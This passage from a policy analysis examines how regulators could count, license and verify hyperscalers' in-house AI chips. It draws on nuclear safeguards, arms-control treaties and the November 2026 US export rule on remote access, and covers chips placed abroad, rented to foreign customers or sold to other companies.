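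The IAEA decides how often to count nuclear material based partly on how quickly a state could turn missing material into a weapon. It estimates one to three weeks for plutonium oxide and one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel. Baker gives typical inspection intervals of one, three or twelve months, depending on the material.

The same reasoning applies to chips. At half their peak 8-bit speed, 400 Ironwoods would need about 125 days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A quarterly count would reveal the gap before the run finished, but an annual count could easily come too late. The same chips would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ operations, so an annual count would be enough for that limit.

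The IAEA also has a useful rule on the burden of proof. Its board can act without proof that a state has diverted anything, if the agency is "not able to verify" that nothing was diverted. Baker points out that in practice the agency doesn't report every anomaly. A chip law could adopt both the rule and the restraint by giving the operator time to correct clerical mistakes, then treating any unexplained gap as a breach in itself.

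### Numbering missiles

The START treaty of 1991 limited the long-range nuclear weapons of the United States and the Soviet Union. Satellites can count missile silos, which stay where they are. Mobile missiles on trucks and trains are harder to count by satellite, and START required tags for these. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the treaty, defines a tag as a production number that never repeats. The country that owned the missile applied the number using its own technology.

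A number on a missile is of little use without a record of where the missile should be. START's rules on notices, set out in the US State Department's *Notification Protocol*, required a country reporting a change to give the location and date and, for mobile missiles, the identifier. New START, signed in 2010, extended the numbering to all the long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. By 2012 the two governments had exchanged more than 2,300 notices, according to the *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. Each also carried out 18 inspections in 2011, the most the treaty allowed.

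Eighteen visits a year could guard against false entries in a much larger set of records because the inspected side had to declare in advance where each numbered missile was. If an inspector found a missile whose number was listed at another base, the declaration was false. Baker argues that detailed reports are useful even when a state intends to lie, because its lies must then be more detailed, and a visit to one site can expose them.

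None of this required electronics inside the missile. A visible serial number could likewise identify a chip, if inspectors could open the machine and read it. The cryptographic identity in a chip's root of trust would be harder to copy, but Google issues that identity for its own TPUs. A regulator worried about counterfeit numbers could attach its own tamper-evident seal to each board, much as the IAEA does with containers.

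### Watching the factory gate

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. To check that missile plants were not shipping a banned type, each side posted monitors outside the other's factory. Together, the INF Treaty and START applied this monitoring to three plants. Baker describes 30 monitors living nearby and watching the perimeter around the clock. The monitors did not enter the factory, but anything big enough to hold a banned missile had to leave through a few designated exits, where they could measure it and, if necessary, X-ray it.

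New START dropped monitoring at the factory gate, and opinions differ on how much that mattered. The Heritage Foundation's *New START* counts the loss of measures for mobile missiles among the treaty's most significant weaknesses, because without them a country might build a covert force. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* responds that Russia still had to give 48 hours' notice before a missile left the plant, so American satellites could watch for it. It argues that this notice, together with identifiers, data exchanges and inspections, was enough to detect any militarily significant breach. According to Baker, the chief American negotiator considered the gate monitoring expensive and not very useful.

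The case for dropping tags on each item is fairly strong if the aim is to catch important violations rather than every stray missile. According to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for Congress, the United States usually aimed to detect a militarily significant violation in time to respond. But the argument relies on satellites, which can't detect a crate of chips leaving a packaging plant. A guard checking for large objects wouldn't help either, because an accelerator fits in a backpack.

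Even so, the factory is the best place to get a delivery figure that doesn't come from the operator. The packaging plant could send the auditor each shipment's serial numbers before it leaves, and inspectors could open a few crates. This would be closer to New START's 48-hour notice than to the INF Treaty's fence. An independent delivery figure matters most when a fleet is growing quickly. If a fleet doubles in a year and retires nothing, that year's deliveries equal the number of chips it started with, so a false delivery figure can hide far more chips than a false repair record.

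### Chips that stay and chips that move

The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe relied on counting by site. It limited tanks, armored vehicles, artillery, combat aircraft and attack helicopters, and allowed each of the two Cold War alliances 20,000 tanks. Governments declared how much equipment they had at each site, and inspectors visited to count it, without tracking each tank through its working life. The parties have since abandoned the treaty, but it is a precedent for site counts on a larger scale than those under the missile treaties.

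A hyperscaler's in-house chips should be easier to count than an army's tanks. Most will probably stay in one building for their working lives, and one company records their arrival and removal. A regulator could get a reliable account of the fleet from building totals, delivery and retirement records, and a list of serial numbers to sample from. If it also required notice of every move, it would receive many reports of routine board replacements.

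Seals would be most useful on equipment that people rarely need to reach. The IAEA can leave a reactor core under seal between refuelings, which may be 18 months apart. But technicians need regular access to working servers, so a seal on each rack would soon become a nuisance. Sealing the store of spare chips and the cage of retired ones would make more sense, because equipment there should sit untouched.

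Site accounts are much weaker once chips leave the site. Suppose Google sells 400 TPUs to a bank and records the shipment correctly. The account for Google's site balances whether the chips reach the bank or disappear on the way. To confirm that they arrived, a regulator needs the 400 serial numbers from Google and a matching receipt from the bank. If the bank later resells the chips, it has to report the same numbers again.

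The law could therefore require operators to account for chips by site while the chips are in their custody, and to report each chip individually when it leaves. Operators could also have to report chips they transfer to their own sites abroad, because the regulator may have fewer powers there. They would have to keep serial numbers from the start, but most of the reporting would apply only to chips that move.

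### What the accounts missed in Iraq

Iraq had accepted IAEA safeguards on all its peaceful nuclear material, but in 1991, after the Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it had come close to making a nuclear weapon. According to Baker, part of the secret program had operated in buildings next to the ones inspectors were visiting.

The accounts had not failed at the job the IAEA used them for. Baker finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under comprehensive safeguards, although Iraq planned to do so after it invaded Kuwait. But inspections concentrated on declared sites. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities while under comprehensive safeguards agreements. The risk of detection may well have deterred diversion at declared sites, but a government could still build elsewhere.

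Several historians whom Baker cites think the negotiators had expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants, or had considered wider inspection rights politically impossible. After Iraq, the IAEA began using some powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples. It also started a reform, Programme 93+2, that aimed to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. This led in 1997 to the model Additional Protocol, an agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards.

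Besides its nuclear material, a state with an Additional Protocol must declare other buildings on nuclear sites, some research, and the manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit these places, generally with 24 hours' notice, and can ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country. Baker reports that samples from three suspected sites in Iran contained uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

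A law on in-house chips should cover buildings next to declared AI data centers from the start. Inspectors who can enter only the halls that Google lists as AI data centers could miss an undeclared cluster in the next building. They also need the right to question suppliers and to visit a suspicious site at short notice, even if the operator has classified it as a warehouse or an ordinary cloud facility.

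Leaving those powers for later would be risky. The Additional Protocol needed each country's separate consent, and many countries had not adopted it when Baker wrote. A domestic legislature can amend its law more easily, but by then companies will have built campuses and signed contracts based on the old one. Baker recommends starting with a limited system whose legal powers leave room for growth. Nuclear safeguards developed in roughly this way, from research reactors to all declared facilities and then to a search for undeclared ones.

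Chips are harder to find than nuclear material in one respect, because they don't shed telltale particles. Inspectors would have to rely more on supplier records, power use, heat and tips from insiders. Even nuclear inspectors can take years to become confident that they have missed nothing. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear activity existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol.

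### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The most obvious difference is scale. New START allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*. The single data center in the example has more than 160 times that many chips.

Baker shows that random sampling makes the large number of chips less of an obstacle to inspection. He assumed, very cautiously, that the world might have 2.5 billion relevant chips and that a serious violation would require using 10,000 to 100,000 of them for a year. On those assumptions, inspectors would have to examine between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. He estimates that the IAEA examines a roughly comparable number of items in its stocktakes, about 140,000 a year.

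Chips have become much faster since Baker wrote in 2023, so a smaller gap now matters, but his figure for the stock was far higher than today's actual stock. With 30 million chips and a gap of 1,000, about 69,000 checks would give the same 90 percent chance of detecting the gap. Baker also allowed for each check to put 100 chips out of use for a day. Idling a 64-chip cube of Ironwoods to read one serial number would stay within that allowance.

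The speed at which chips are replaced changes the job more. Plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, and missiles can serve for decades. An accelerator may be worth little to a frontier developer after several years, so an old gap in the accounts gradually becomes less dangerous. Baker suggests storing retired chips until they are obsolete, as an alternative to watching their destruction. But operators install new chips so quickly that last year's inventory is a poor guide to what they have now. Chip accounts therefore need frequent updates, especially for deliveries.

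Commercial secrecy is a smaller problem for counting than companies might suggest. The IAEA lets a state keep its most sensitive design documents on its own premises. It can also draw a special material balance area around a secret process, so inspectors measure what goes in and out without learning how the process works. Under New START, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile through a soft cover that hid their design. Inspectors can likewise count TPUs without seeing Gemini's code or weights.

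Baker quotes a 1998 IAEA history that reported no substantiated leak of confidential safeguards information since 1970. Companies had good reason to worry about inspections, but the IAEA seems to have managed the risk of leaks well over those decades.

States may not accept the same cost or intrusion for AI as they did for nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated nuclear inspections after Hiroshima and the Cuban Missile Crisis, whereas some of the AI risks a treaty might address remain more speculative, as Baker acknowledges.

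The comparison fails most seriously because chips can be misused without being moved. A country that wants to turn civilian plutonium into a bomb has to take it out of its declared place, which leaves a gap in the accounts. A forbidden training job runs on chips that stay in their racks, so material unaccounted for (MUF) would be zero, and a certified count under the Chip Security Act would also find nothing missing.

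Nuclear inspectors face a milder version of this problem. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium for a power station or, after rearrangement, for a weapon, so inspectors also have to check what an enrichment plant is making. They can do that by measuring the enriched uranium. Checking what a chip has been used for is harder, because a trained model is a file that the operator can copy or encrypt, and the chip looks the same after training.

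Baker's proposal uses features on the chips, such as a tamper-evident log of activity, to check what the chips have done. It does not rely on a count for this. The inspections would establish that the declared chips were present and that nobody had altered those features.

Ansari draws a different lesson from the IAEA. He thinks governance hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break, as long as tampering leaves evidence that inspectors can find. This standard is more realistic, and nuclear seals already work this way. But he finds that the mechanisms a treaty would need most, including on-chip metering, are among the least mature. A regulator could start keeping accounts of the in-house chips at each site with printed serial numbers and ordinary inspectors, but it could not yet buy proven tamper-evident hardware for monitoring the computation itself.

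## What changes when the chips are placed abroad or rented to foreign customers?

A hyperscaler can place its chips abroad or rent them to foreign customers without selling them, and US export law has long treated the two differently. Shipping a TPU from Iowa to Google's own data center in Finland is an export even though Google keeps custody, but letting a foreign company run programs on a TPU in Iowa is not an export.

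The same approach let Chinese companies rent chips abroad that they could not buy. A new US rule closed much of that gap in November 2026. It requires operators to know who their customers are, but it doesn't require any features in the chips. An operator that keeps custody of its chips can follow the rule more easily, but placing them abroad puts them within reach of another government.

### The 2009 position on cloud computing

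The US position dates from January 2009, when the Commerce Department's export-control office advised that its rules did not cover computing capacity provided over a network. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that an export happened when hardware or code left the country, or when a foreigner could download software. A foreign customer who only ran a program on an American server was therefore not receiving an export, provided the customer got no code, license key or controlled technology.

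A tenant who trains an AI model on rented chips can download the finished model, so the distinction works badly for AI, though it is sensible for ordinary business software.

The gap became more obvious as hardware controls grew stricter. According to a legal article on Mondaq, sending advanced chips to a company based in China has required a license since November 2023, even if the chips go to the company's office in another country. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still rent H100s from a local data center, even though a seller would have needed a license to ship it the same chips.

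The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, as an interim final rule, which means it applies immediately while the government collects comments, until January 19, 2027. It aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule refers to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI," a term that an executive order introduced.

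The rule puts a condition on exporting the hardware, so whoever sends a chip abroad has to consider who will use it. It does not redefine renting as an export, so the 2009 position still applies, though more narrowly.

### How much computing is too much?

The rule requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center that will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company based elsewhere also counts if its ultimate parent is in one of those places.

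TPP, the speed measure used in US export controls, is about 15,800 for an H100 and about 36,900 for an Ironwood, so it takes 758 H100s to cross the threshold but only 326 Ironwoods. Five 64-chip Ironwood cubes come to about 11.8 million TPP, just under the threshold, and a sixth exceeds it. A full pod of 9,216 chips has about 28 times the threshold.

The rule applies equally to TPUs and GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip Nvidia makes), whether or not the designer has ever sold the chip. Morrison Foerster's list of the export classifications covered includes advanced accelerators and the computers that contain them. The usual allowance for foreign-made products with a small share of American parts does not apply, so a covered US chip remains subject to the rule when it is mounted in a foreign-made server.

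TPP measures speed, not total work. Read literally, the rule would require a license for a Chinese tenant to use six cubes in Finland for an afternoon but not to use five all year, even though five cubes running at half their peak 8-bit speed would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over five months. Egan and Heim's proposal to count a customer's total operations would handle this better. A limit on speed is easier to apply, though, because an operator knows how many chips it is about to rent out but may not know how long the customer will keep them.

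Operators also have to add up computing across "linked data centers", which share resources, balance work and copy data as a single system. Suppose a Chinese company rents 200 Ironwoods from Google in the Netherlands and another 200 in Singapore. Each group is below the threshold, but together they exceed it, at about 14.8 million TPP. If the two sites are linked, the arrangement needs a license. Hyperscalers connect their sites with private networks, so this rule could matter a great deal to them. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

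It is less clear whether an operator has to add up the computing it rents to different customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 200 Ironwoods at one site, neither would exceed the limit alone. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests that the combined figure counts, but elsewhere the rule refers to computing provided to "an entity". Morrison Foerster names how to aggregate as a key issue for public comments.

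The government will consider license applications case by case, which for the fastest chips is more lenient than its policy on shipments. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) also began considering some chip exports to China case by case, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, while Ironwood is much too fast. A Chinese company would therefore have very little chance of importing even one Ironwood, but it could rent 320 of them in Finland without a license.

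### What the operator has to know

The license requirement depends on "knowledge", which US export regulations define to include awareness that a circumstance is highly probable. The regulations treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as evidence of that awareness, so an operator can't escape the requirement by declining to ask who owns a customer. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects data centers and chip exporters to investigate direct and indirect ownership.

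Finding out who will use exported chips is simpler for in-house chips than for chips sold to other companies. When Nvidia's chips go to a foreign cloud company through a reseller, Nvidia may have to ask the reseller about the cloud company's future customers. When Google sends TPUs to its own site abroad, it is both the exporter and the operator. It has the contracts and usage records, so it could hardly claim not to know what its sales staff had agreed to.

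The licensing duty continues after the chips arrive. If Google sends a pod to Finland to run Gemini and decides a year later to rent six cubes of it to a Chinese company, it needs a license before the service starts, because the use of the chips has changed even though nothing crosses a border. The same applies to a later owner who had no part in the original shipment.

Data centers that were already providing this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of these older arrangements open to challenge, understandably, since the government had advised for years that renting out computing was not an export.

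The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The government argues that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption is generous to large Chinese internet companies, and it will be hard to enforce because a chip used to rank videos can also train a language model, and the operator usually can't tell which it is doing.

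A governance feature could help here. A tenant could use attestation to show the operator that its rented machines had started with an approved recommender program. The operator would still need someone to inspect that program and confirm that it could do nothing else. For the rest of the rule, Google's customer records are more useful than any data the chip could provide.

### Licenses for five more countries

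The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, no matter who will use them. The government considers the risk of diversion unusually high in these countries and can add others to the list. Licenses were already required for many other destinations, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

Companies based in the United States do not need the new country licenses for chips they receive in the five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. Google can therefore send TPUs to its own site in Singapore without a license, while a Singaporean cloud company buying the same systems would need one. Google would be both the exporter and the recipient of its in-house chips, so the report would be another statement by Google about its own hardware.

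The limit on serving Chinese customers applies despite the exclusion. The table shows how both parts of the rule apply to Ironwood TPUs that Google keeps in its own custody.

| Location of the TPUs | User | License needed under the November rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa | Google | No |
| Iowa | Chinese company using a full pod | Apparently not, because nobody exports the chips |
| Finland | Google | No |
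| Finland | Chinese company using five cubes | No, if it has no other computing that counts toward the total |
| Finland | Chinese company using six cubes | Yes, unless the recommender exemption applies |
| Singapore | Google | No, if the exporter meets the reporting conditions |
| Singapore | Chinese company using six cubes | Yes, unless the recommender exemption applies |

### Foreign tenants in American data centers

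The rule is slightly unclear about whether it covers American data centers. Its summary refers to "overseas data centers", but its background section refers to data centers "wherever located", which could include one in Iowa. The rule still applies only when there is an export, reexport or in-country transfer, as in the Chip Security Act. A TPU that arrives in Iowa from a factory in Taiwan and stays there involves none of these.

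A Chinese company could therefore apparently rent a whole Ironwood pod in Iowa without a license under this rule, though other US controls might still apply. Treating Iowa more leniently makes some sense, because American officials can use their legal powers over Google there without another government's help. But those powers are useful only if officials learn about the job in time, and the rule does not require Google to report it.

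The Remote Access Security Act would add a new category of "remote access" to export-control law, allowing the Commerce Department to regulate a foreigner's use of a controlled chip over a network as well as the movement of the chip itself. Michael Lawler, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced the bill in April 2025, and the House passed it on January 12, 2026. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* attributes the House's action partly to a widespread view that Commerce lacked clear authority over cloud computing.

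That may also explain why the November rule is tied to hardware shipments. A rule about chips leaving the country relies on powers that Commerce has used for decades, while a direct limit on renting out a chip in Iowa would be easier to challenge in court.

The Remote Access Security Act would authorize Commerce to write rules on rentals but would not itself limit any. Commerce could choose not to regulate American data centers, or it could set a threshold like the one it uses abroad. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, advises cloud companies to expect more checks on foreign customers and to keep better records of individual transactions.

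The bill does not appear to have become law. The Senate has a companion bill, S. 3519, and the *Remote Access Security Act* page on congress.wiki, an unofficial legislative tracker, lists the House bill's last step as referral to the Senate Banking Committee. In November, lawmakers were trying to add several export-control measures to the annual defense bill, according to *US chip curbs put South-east Asia’s data centre ambitions to the test* (Wen, 2026). The Chip Security Act is in that bill, but it is unclear whether the Remote Access Security Act is too.

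### What custody abroad cannot guarantee

In-house chips are already in use outside the United States. Google Cloud has offered TPUs from sites in the Netherlands and Singapore for years. In November 2025, Amazon and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, announced a plan for Amazon to deploy and manage up to 150,000 accelerators in Riyadh, including both Trainium and Nvidia chips. Google also has a US$15 billion project in Malaysia, according to the country's prime minister, but how many TPUs it will contain is unclear.

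At all of these sites, the operator keeps custody of its chips only if the host state allows it. Google's guards can stop thieves from entering a building, but not the police. In 2022 the Russian authorities seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary, which then filed for bankruptcy. A government willing to do that could also seize a data center.

A seizure would be more dangerous than an ordinary theft, because a state that took the whole building would also get most of the boards, network and software that the TPUs need, already connected, and perhaps copies of model weights. It would lose access to Google's updates and support, but it could pressure local staff who knew how to run the machines.

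If each chip needed an expiring license that Google issued from the United States, seized chips would stop working when their last license ran out, which custody cannot ensure. The licenses would have to be short, because a full pod can perform 10²⁵ operations in five and a half days, and a monthly license could leave time for five training runs of that size. A daily license would prevent even one, but a long failure in the licensing system could then shut down a data center whose operator had done nothing wrong.

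Host governments would have good reason to object, because the same license would let Washington order Google to switch off computing that their hospitals and banks relied on. Even a friendly host such as Finland might reasonably ask why it should accept that risk.

Google might get part of the benefit of a lock in the TPU from the security system it built for Private AI Compute. It could refuse to issue new credentials to servers at a seized site, which would cut the site off from the rest of the fleet. However, this might not stop someone from installing different software on the host computers and using the chips in isolation.

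A host government can also interfere without seizing the chips. It could order the operator to prioritize government projects, hand over a tenant's data or keep serving a customer that the United States wanted cut off. It could forbid the operator to send customer records abroad, even if an American license required it to. The operator would then have to break one country's law or close the site. American inspectors would also need the host's consent to visit.

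Some states also require a local partner. Because of Chinese rules, a local company, 21Vianet, runs Microsoft's Azure cloud service in China. The Riyadh plan formally gives Amazon more control, because Amazon will manage the accelerators. But the Saudi state owns its partner, so Amazon would find it hard to resist a demand that the partner and the government both made.

The table compares three safeguards against events that could happen at a foreign site.

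| Event | Timed location signal | Operator's signed count | Expiring license on the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves take chips to another country | Reveals the move if the chips answer | Reveals that chips are missing | Stops the chips after it expires |
| The host state seizes the building | Shows the chips in the right place | The operator can no longer certify control | Stops the chips after it expires |
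| The host state orders the operator to run a job | Shows the chips in the right place | Shows nothing missing | No effect unless the issuer finds out and refuses to renew |
| The operator secretly rents chips to a barred customer | Shows the chips in the right place | Shows nothing missing | No effect if the operator controls the license |

The case for a chip-level lock therefore depends on the host country. In the Netherlands, a seizure is so unlikely that a lock would be hard to justify given its cost and the diplomatic trouble. The case is stronger for a very large cluster in a country whose relations with the United States might change during the chips' working lives. If a reliable lock existed, the Commerce Department could require it as a condition of an export license to such a country.

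### How host governments have reacted

Malaysia has a lot to lose and has responded most fully. It attracted RM123.5 billion in data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, and *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that projects counting on Chinese demand are now at risk. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reports that bankers had stopped work on about half of the financing deals for new data centers before the rule came out.

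In the government's first response, on November 18, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers should comply and that Malaysia would inform all 117 approved projects once it knew exactly what the United States required. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that he also wanted clarification on licensing and on services to third parties. The question about third parties matters most to operators because the new limit depends on whom they serve.

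By December 1, Johari sounded less patient. He told parliament that Malaysia was struggling to enforce the rules because it had no proper records of who was importing the chips, and he asked the United States for the names. "How do they expect us to enforce", he asked (*Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, The News International, 2026). His complaint is fair, because the American rule threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter chip controls and a lower status in the export-control system, but Malaysia can't act against importers it doesn't know about.

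The Chip Security Act would allow Commerce to keep a record of exported chips, which could fill this gap if Commerce shared it. The problem is smaller for in-house chips because Malaysia, for example, knows that Google is building there and could require it to declare its TPUs.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies, but not similar conditions on companies from China or elsewhere. *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (Straits Times, 2026) reports that he was referring to a requirement that chips American companies make in Malaysia go only to the United States. That requirement differs from the November rule's limit on data centers, so he may have been describing a separate part of the negotiations. Either way, the American limit on Chinese tenants applies to controlled chips in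 Malaysia no matter who operates them, so it is hard to see how Malaysia could accept it only for American companies.

### Can the United States enforce the rule?

The Megaspeed case is a good test of the difficulty. Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, is under US investigation over whether it helped customers get around chip controls, which it denies. The New York Times reported that its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, ran Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Alibaba in a data center in Johor, southern Malaysia, according to *Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026). A third company, YTL, owned the building.

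In November the United States put seven companies, including Megaspeed and Speedmatrix, on its trade blacklist. Malaysia responded by preparing to advise data centers not to host them, lease them space or provide them services. US agents and Singaporean officials had checked Megaspeed as early as June 2025, about 17 months before the blacklisting.

Johari had said he needed to see shipping manifests before he could accuse anyone of re-exporting chips. Manifests would be the right evidence for smuggling, but they would not reveal a rental. If Speedmatrix ran the chips in Johor for Alibaba, the hardware could have stayed at the location listed in the paperwork, and a location check would have found nothing wrong. Investigators would have needed the contracts, payments and access records, which the operator held.

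For TPUs at Google's own sites, those records belong to a large American company that US officials can question and fine. That makes the rule easier to enforce against Google than against a small foreign cloud company.

A Chinese customer could still deceive Google by renting through a front company, or stay within the rule by using several operators. Five operators could each rent the customer five cubes of Ironwoods, for a total of 1,600 chips and 59 million TPP, nearly five times the threshold. If the operators' data centers were not linked, none of them would need a license, and each could meet the rule's general requirement to check customers without learning what the others had rented out.

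Splitting the chips this way would make it harder to train one large model, because the sites would have to exchange data over slower connections. It would hardly affect inference, since each site could run its own copy of a finished model and answer different users. The government says the rule is meant to limit both training and running advanced models. To limit inference, the government would need operators to report their larger rentals to Chinese customers, even those below the threshold, so that someone could add them up.

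## What changes when the chips are sold or hosted by someone else?

An in-house chip is fairly easy to govern because one well-known company knows where it is and who is using it. After Google sells a chip, the buyer has that information, and Google knows only what the buyer reports. If the buyer resells the chip, Google may never learn who has it.

But a sale also makes a feature on the chip more credible. When Google runs its own TPUs, their attestation is weak evidence of what Google is doing, because Google controls every step that produces it. If a bank buys the TPUs and runs the server, Google still signs the firmware but no longer operates the chips. The bank can't sign altered firmware, and Google has no obvious reason to help it deceive a regulator. A feature that added little in Google's own data center could therefore become worth having once another company runs the chip.

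### Who could vouch for the chips?

Hosting can divide custody of the chips among several companies. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025) described the plan for the first 400,000 Ironwoods in Anthropic's order. Broadcom would sell the finished racks to Anthropic for about $10 billion. Fluidstack would install, test and repair the hardware in data centers supplied by TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, which both started out mining cryptocurrency.

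Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that the notes cover Anthropic's chip rent, so another company may own some of the chips Anthropic uses.

In an arrangement like this, Fluidstack's technicians handle the chips, so Fluidstack can certify how many there are and where they are. Anthropic runs the software, so it can certify who uses the chips and for what. The landlord can report the building's power use, while a lender or leasing company may know only the terms of its contract. A law that required "the owner" to certify everything could therefore put that duty on a company that had never seen the chips. Each company should instead certify what it can observe, which would also let the regulator compare their reports.

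In a joint venture, the venture itself should certify who uses the chips. *Inside Blackstone's Bid to Rule Over AI Financing* (Campbell) reports that Blackstone promised $5 billion to buy 500 megawatts of TPUs for its venture with Google. At about 1 kilowatt per chip, that is roughly 500,000 chips. ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026) identifies the company as Crux AI and its head as Benjamin Treynor Sloss, a former Google executive. Having a former executive in charge doesn't give Google custody of the chips, so Google could certify their users only if Crux AI shared its records.

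After an outright sale, a buyer that uses all the chips itself can certify everything it runs on them. A buyer that rents them out replaces Google as the operator. It chooses the tenants but, like Google, has only a limited view of their work. Oracle reportedly agreed to give the Chinese company Tencent access to about 100,000 advanced accelerators in Southeast Asia for five years (Patrizio, 2026, *Oracle reportedly lands $7B GPU deal for Tencent*). When Oracle starts offering TPUs in 2027, Google will depend on Oracle's customer checks.

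| Arrangement | Who can certify location | Who can certify users | Who can certify use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another firm hosts chips for one customer | The host | The customer | The customer |
| Joint venture | The venture | The venture, for its direct tenants | Mostly the tenants |
| Sale to a company that uses the chips itself | The buyer | The buyer | The buyer |
| Sale to a company that rents them out | The buyer | The buyer, for its direct tenants | Mostly the tenants |

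Google can certify what it shipped in all four cases, but it needs somebody else's records for anything later.

The new operators may also be less capable or less trusted than Google. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) lists trading firms, retailers and universities among Google's TPU customers, though most probably still rent the chips. The Information reports that Sundar Pichai said hardware will go to a "select group of customers", particularly in finance and frontier AI. Those companies should be able to keep an inventory of their chips. Trust is a harder question, especially if the buyer is close to a foreign government. *Google TPUs are becoming a market product* (Peddie) reports that G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, is exploring TPUs for national AI infrastructure.

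Selling chips also makes audits harder. Suppose an auditor wants a 95 percent chance of noticing that 1,000 chips are missing from a fleet of 200,000. If Google holds them all, about 600 random checks are enough. If 40 buyers hold 5,000 each, the auditor needs about 15 checks per buyer to have the same chance of catching any one buyer that has lost 1,000. That is still about 600 checks in total, but the auditor has to visit 40 companies and understand 40 sets of records.

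### Too late for a new circuit

A company that decides to sell a chip already in production can change its firmware but can't add a circuit. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy et al., 2026) puts the time to design, fabricate and deploy an accelerator at two to three years. The first TPU took only 15 months, according to *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (2017), but it was a much simpler chip, and its engineers left out hardware support for sparsity to save time. A governance feature that no law required would be an obvious thing to drop under the same time pressure.

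Google's TPU sales show how tight the timing is. Alphabet announced them on April 29, 2026, and Constellation Research reports that deliveries began that quarter, so the first shipment came at most two months after the announcement. Google had made its plans earlier. Patel and colleagues say they told clients in August 2025 that Google would sell TPU systems to several outside customers, but even that was less than 11 months before the quarter ended.

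If a TPU delivered on June 30, 2026 took two to three years to develop, work on its design began between mid-2023 and mid-2024. At the pace of the first TPU, work would have begun by the end of March 2025. If Google was already planning to sell TPUs in 2023, it did not say so publicly.

A quick successor doesn't necessarily help. TPU v3 followed v2 by about a year, but Google's Jouppi said in a presentation that the team could make only limited changes to the logic because most of its members were still getting v2 to work.

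Development is speeding up, though. Peddie reports in *Google accelerates TPU cadence for AI* that Google has gone from a new TPU every two years to two processors in one year. If a feature misses one chip, the wait for the next will be shorter. In April 2025, DIGITIMES reported that Google hoped to use AI tools to cut the development cycle to between six and nine months. If Google achieves that, a company might be able to add a circuit after deciding to sell a chip and before shipping it. But manufacturing and testing would add several months if the target covers only design.

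A company can change the machine around a chip without changing the chip itself. Google announced the TPU 8t in April 2026 and the TPU 8tx in November. Selected customers will be able to run the 8tx in their own data centers. TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips* reports that the 8tx uses the same accelerator silicon as the 8t but replaces Google's own host processor with one from AMD. The AMD processor checks each accelerator's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory.

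This is a useful precedent for retrofitting. In an Ironwood rack, the host computers sit on separate trays from the TPUs and connect to them by cable, so technicians could in principle replace the hosts and keep the TPUs. Replacing the hosts for Anthropic's first 400,000 Ironwoods would be a large job, because there are about 100,000 of them. It would work only if the TPU already had an identity for the new host to check.

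With the 8tx, a second company does the checking, so the evidence depends less on Google. But like other confidential computing, it hides tenants' work from the operator, and it doesn't record how much training the chips have done.

The other option is to use firmware to add an expiring license to existing accelerators, as Petrie and Aarne suggest. Google could install this firmware only on the TPUs it sells. It should do so before shipping them, because a buyer can refuse a later update. A chip with rollback protection also rejects older firmware, so the buyer couldn't simply go back to a version without the license check.

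The buyer would still have physical possession of the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the firmware's signature. A chip without protection against this may accept firmware that it should reject. An attacker would have to get past the guards to try this in Google's building, but a dishonest buyer could practice in private for months.

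### How far does a buyer still depend on Google?

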